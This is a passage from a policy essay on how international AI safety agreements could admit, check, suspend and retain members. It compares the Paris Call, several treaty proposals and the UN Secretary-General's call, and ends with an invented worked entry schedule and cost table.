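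Holding back the best material makes joining look less attractive. Each step also gives existing members a chance to delay a newcomer for unrelated reasons, as Austria did when it kept Bulgaria and Romania out of the Schengen area over migration. An independent checker should therefore decide whether a newcomer has earned the next step.

### Votes on the rules

Newcomers should be able to discuss safety rules but not vote on them until they comply. Otherwise, they could vote for repeated deadline extensions like those the WTO granted on patents. They could still vote on budgets and aid.

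Governments that already complain about rules written without them will dislike this. It also protects the rules only against newcomers, so the agreement should not let a single founder block the appointment of inspectors, as the United States blocked the appointment of the WTO's appeal judges.

### Checks, suspension and exit

Self-grading did not speed up pollution cuts under Responsible Care. Outside checks could help, but auditors are scarce and may learn secrets. Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal in which private auditors would run routine tests that need only an ordinary user's access, while public bodies with security clearances would run tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Countries without their own AI safety institute could share a regional one.

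Even good auditors can't certify that a model is safe, as the British institute has said about its own tests. The agreement should therefore require newcomers to run specified tests, disclose the results and act on them.

Suspension should take effect automatically when a checker confirms a missed duty, unless the members vote to stop it. WTO rulings worked this way until 2019, whereas the EU's main penalty for Hungary needed every other member's agreement and never reached a vote. An automatic rule can be too harsh on members whose lateness is harmless, such as the countries with no nuclear industry that were years late with their inspection agreements. Applying duties only to developers of powerful models would avoid most of this problem. Suspension should stop benefits but leave the inspectors in place, because everyone else is less safe when a careless developer goes unmonitored.

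The agreement must also discourage withdrawal, or members will leave to escape penalties, as Canada did under the Kyoto Protocol. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit clauses of earlier treaties and recommends four months' notice for an agreement that caps the computing used in training. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period, members might be unable to leave in time to respond to an outsider that was catching up.

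A notice period delays departure but does little else to discourage it. The Montreal Protocol gave members a stronger reason to stay, because a member that left would have faced the same trade limits as a country that never joined. This is better than a special penalty for leaving, which would give cautious candidates a reason not to join. Finke expects governments to want a plausible way out, because their view of AI's risks may change quickly.

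### The Paris Call

The Paris Call has almost none of these rules. Official lists of its signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies. The more widely reported count of six countries and ten companies leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but includes the Japanese company Sakana AI.

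The text sets no condition for signing and no deadline for acting afterwards. In one passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. The passage on developers is weaker, saying that they will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with existing practices. A company that has never admitted outside testers could cite its existing practice as a reason not to start.

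Some promises are firmer. Developers commit to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to give whistleblowers confidential channels. The Call addresses risks before release, which the EU's AI Act may not fully cover.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories agreed on no shared limits for risk. President Macron argues that governments and companies have to act together, and that the meeting won commitments on evaluation, incident alerts and developers' responsibility. The Call's text describes it as a foundation, with a common evaluation framework to follow.

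Weak first agreements have led to strong ones, as happened with the ozone treaties. But the Paris Call sets no date for its next step, and CeSIA's criticism will remain valid until the signatories choose one. They could start with the promises they have already made, for example by requiring each developer to demonstrate its shutdown mechanism to an outside evaluator within six months.

### Entry rules in the proposals

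*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a far stricter agreement. Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially better than people at all mental tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitors those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors can count chips, just as they can count the ballast tanks on oil tankers.

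Outsiders would have strong reasons to join. Members could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They would deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out, and could then impose economic sanctions. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

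Those stages apply to the whole agreement, whereas staged admission moves each newcomer up at its own pace. The difference matters for a state that joins after the ban is in force. It could reasonably be given time to locate all its chips, but it would make little sense to let it keep training banned models in the meantime. Transition periods suit duties that take time to perform, such as writing a framework, but not promises to refrain from something that may be irreversible.

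The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would regulate models above a computing threshold instead of banning them. Safety institutes would set the threshold, audit models during development and decide whether the risk was acceptable. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. A country with no such model would have very little to do after joining, which avoids the problem of harmless members missing deadlines. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising incentives, but they do not recommend an entry timetable.

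Adan and colleagues' tiers for the network of safety institutes come closer to a working entry rule. They would admit companies as observers only if the companies kept at least their White House and Seoul promises. Mistral and Inflection would then have had observer status to lose. The network could also try out newcomers, including Chinese research institutions, in temporary working groups, so that a failed collaboration would end with the project. But the network cannot enforce anything, and observer status may be worth little to a large developer.

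Finke addresses how limits would end, which the other proposals mostly leave open. Members would accept limits for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end the agreement. A newcomer would therefore know how long its first commitment lasted, which might make joining easier. But a developer that expects the limits to end can spend the five years preparing to race.

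China's World AI Cooperation Organization has the simplest entry rule. In June 2026, before its founding agreement, Guey and colleagues gave it one point out of five for formal machinery, meaning a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. If it later adopts safety standards, the same text should state when existing members must meet them and whether members that fall short may vote to change the standards.

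| Text | How a party enters | What is due later | Who checks | Pressure on outsiders or leavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Signs | No dates | Outside evaluators "where appropriate"; national authorities | None |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Accepts limits on training and chips | Whole agreement phased in | Inspectors and members' own intelligence agencies | No advanced chips; possible sanctions |
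| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | Accepts rules for models above a threshold | Audits during development | Safety institutes and accredited auditors | Trade and shared benefits suggested |
| Adan and colleagues' tiers | Joins at the level its safety work justifies | No dates | No enforcement mechanism | No access to shared material |
| Finke's agreement | Accepts a limit on computing for training | Conditions for relaxing it within five years | Left to other proposals | Four months' notice |
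| World AI Cooperation Organization | Signs and ratifies | No published safety deadline | No published checks | None |

### Wide entry or a small group first

The strongest argument for wide entry is the need to include both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Scholefield and colleagues say that their treaty would not be effective without both countries. Neither country has joined the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

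Poorer states claim a voice on grounds of both fairness and safety. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that a gap in one country's regulation could become a risk for everyone, and that many developing countries have no meaningful role in setting standards. It favours a system centred on the United Nations, with technical help for countries that lack expertise. Under a meet-first rule, those countries would need that expertise before they could help decide how to share it.

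The same report says that a few rich countries and large companies hold most of the money and technology. Admitting a state with no frontier developer therefore does little at present to reduce the risk from the most powerful models. Large groups are also slower to agree, and Adan and colleagues warn that members with different priorities may settle for the weakest rules they can all accept. A small group can write stricter rules, as Downs and colleagues argued, and share dangerous tests with less risk of a leak.

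McBride and Thierer object to both approaches. They argue that agreements will never bind illiberal states, and that if the United States accepts limits, its rivals will catch up or overtake it. This is a strong argument against a treaty that limits what its members can build and includes only the United States and its allies. It is weaker against an agreement that China has also joined and that inspectors can verify, though nobody has shown that the American or Chinese government would accept such inspections.

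An agreement can combine admitting states before they comply with requiring compliance first if it separates membership from access to secrets. Any state could join on basic terms, such as reporting incidents and accepting inspections where it has powerful models, while a smaller group that meets the full standard shares sensitive tests and writes the strictest rules. The smaller group must be open to any state that qualifies, including China. Limits on training are different, because they would do little for long unless both the United States and China took part.

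### The UN call

At the close of a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres also said that no single model of managing AI risk suits every country, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

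So far the main follow-up has come from Guterres. The next day he told the UN Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He pointed to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum, as the place where every country has a voice. But according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he leaves office at the end of December. His successor will therefore have to hold governments to the deadline.

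In September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). There is less agreement on binding rules. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that AI executives are divided over slowing development, and that an agreement several of them signed with President Trump in September relies mainly on self-regulation.

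Participants at the Barbados summit also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. A UN framework could offer newcomers access to these pools, with a minimum share for every member and more for those that met safety requirements. Making the whole share depend on compliance would be harder to defend, because the summit presented access to computing as a matter of fairness. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

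### A worked entry schedule

Suppose a developer of powerful models that has never written a safety framework joins an agreement that follows the rules above. The dates and figures in this example are invented.

| When | What it owes | What it receives | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Lists its models, admits inspectors, agrees to outside tests of any stronger model before use | A public listing that says "framework due in month 4"; basic test software | Without access for inspectors, membership does not begin |
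| Month 1 | Lets inspectors compare the list with its computing records | Help from other members' engineers | Refusal ends all benefits at once |
| Months 2–3 | Drafts its framework and demonstrates that it can shut down its models | Comments from outside reviewers | The public listing says "overdue" |
| Month 4 | Publishes the framework | A seat in working groups; results of less sensitive tests | It stays at the first stage |
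| Months 5–6 | Tests its strongest model and discloses the results | Help in interpreting them | Working-group access stops after 30 days |
| Month 7 | Undergoes an outside security audit | A list of faults to fix | No sensitive material |
| Month 8 | Passes the audit | Tests for weapons-related abilities, under supervision | Members withhold those tests |
| Months 9–11 | Runs those tests; an outside evaluator repeats a sample; it corrects any failures | Advice on safeguards | Access to sensitive tests stops |
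| Month 12 | Passes a full review | A vote on safety rules and the status of full member | No vote; the listing shows what is missing |

The developer can appeal a finding, but the suspension stays in force during the appeal. After the first year, it must test each new model and pass an annual audit. If it fails to do either, the agreement automatically suspends its vote and sensitive access. To leave, it must give four months' notice, and inspectors stay until that period ends. After it leaves, cloud companies in member countries refuse to sell it computing for large training runs, as they do for any developer outside the agreement.

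In the earlier invented example, a developer that received all the benefits on the first day did better by defaulting. The next table divides the same benefits and costs among the four main stages for both candidates in that example.

| Stage | Value of the benefits | Cost to the first developer | Cost to the second developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: access for inspectors | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Month 4: framework | 20 | 15 | 28 |
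| Month 8: security | 30 | 15 | 28 |
| Month 12: tests and full review | 30 | 20 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 110 |

The first developer gains at every stage, so it completes them all. If it stopped after month 8, it would save 20 but give up 30. Members would not have to take anything away from it during the first year, because they would withhold the next benefit.

The second developer joins and completes the first stage, which is worth slightly more to it than it costs. It then stops, because the remaining stages would cost it 92 and bring in 80. Under a meet-first rule, it would have stayed out. Under the admit-first rule, it has inspectors on site and outside tests of its new models, but it gets no vote and no dangerous material, and its customers can see that its framework is overdue. Members could bring it into full compliance with a little over 12 in aid, paid as it completes the later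 stages.

The schedule fails if, from the beginning, the benefits are worth less to the developer than its costs. A leading company may already have better tests than the agreement can offer and enough customers who never check the public listing. Most of the pressure on that company would have to come from the limits on outsiders, such as losing access to computing or a large market.
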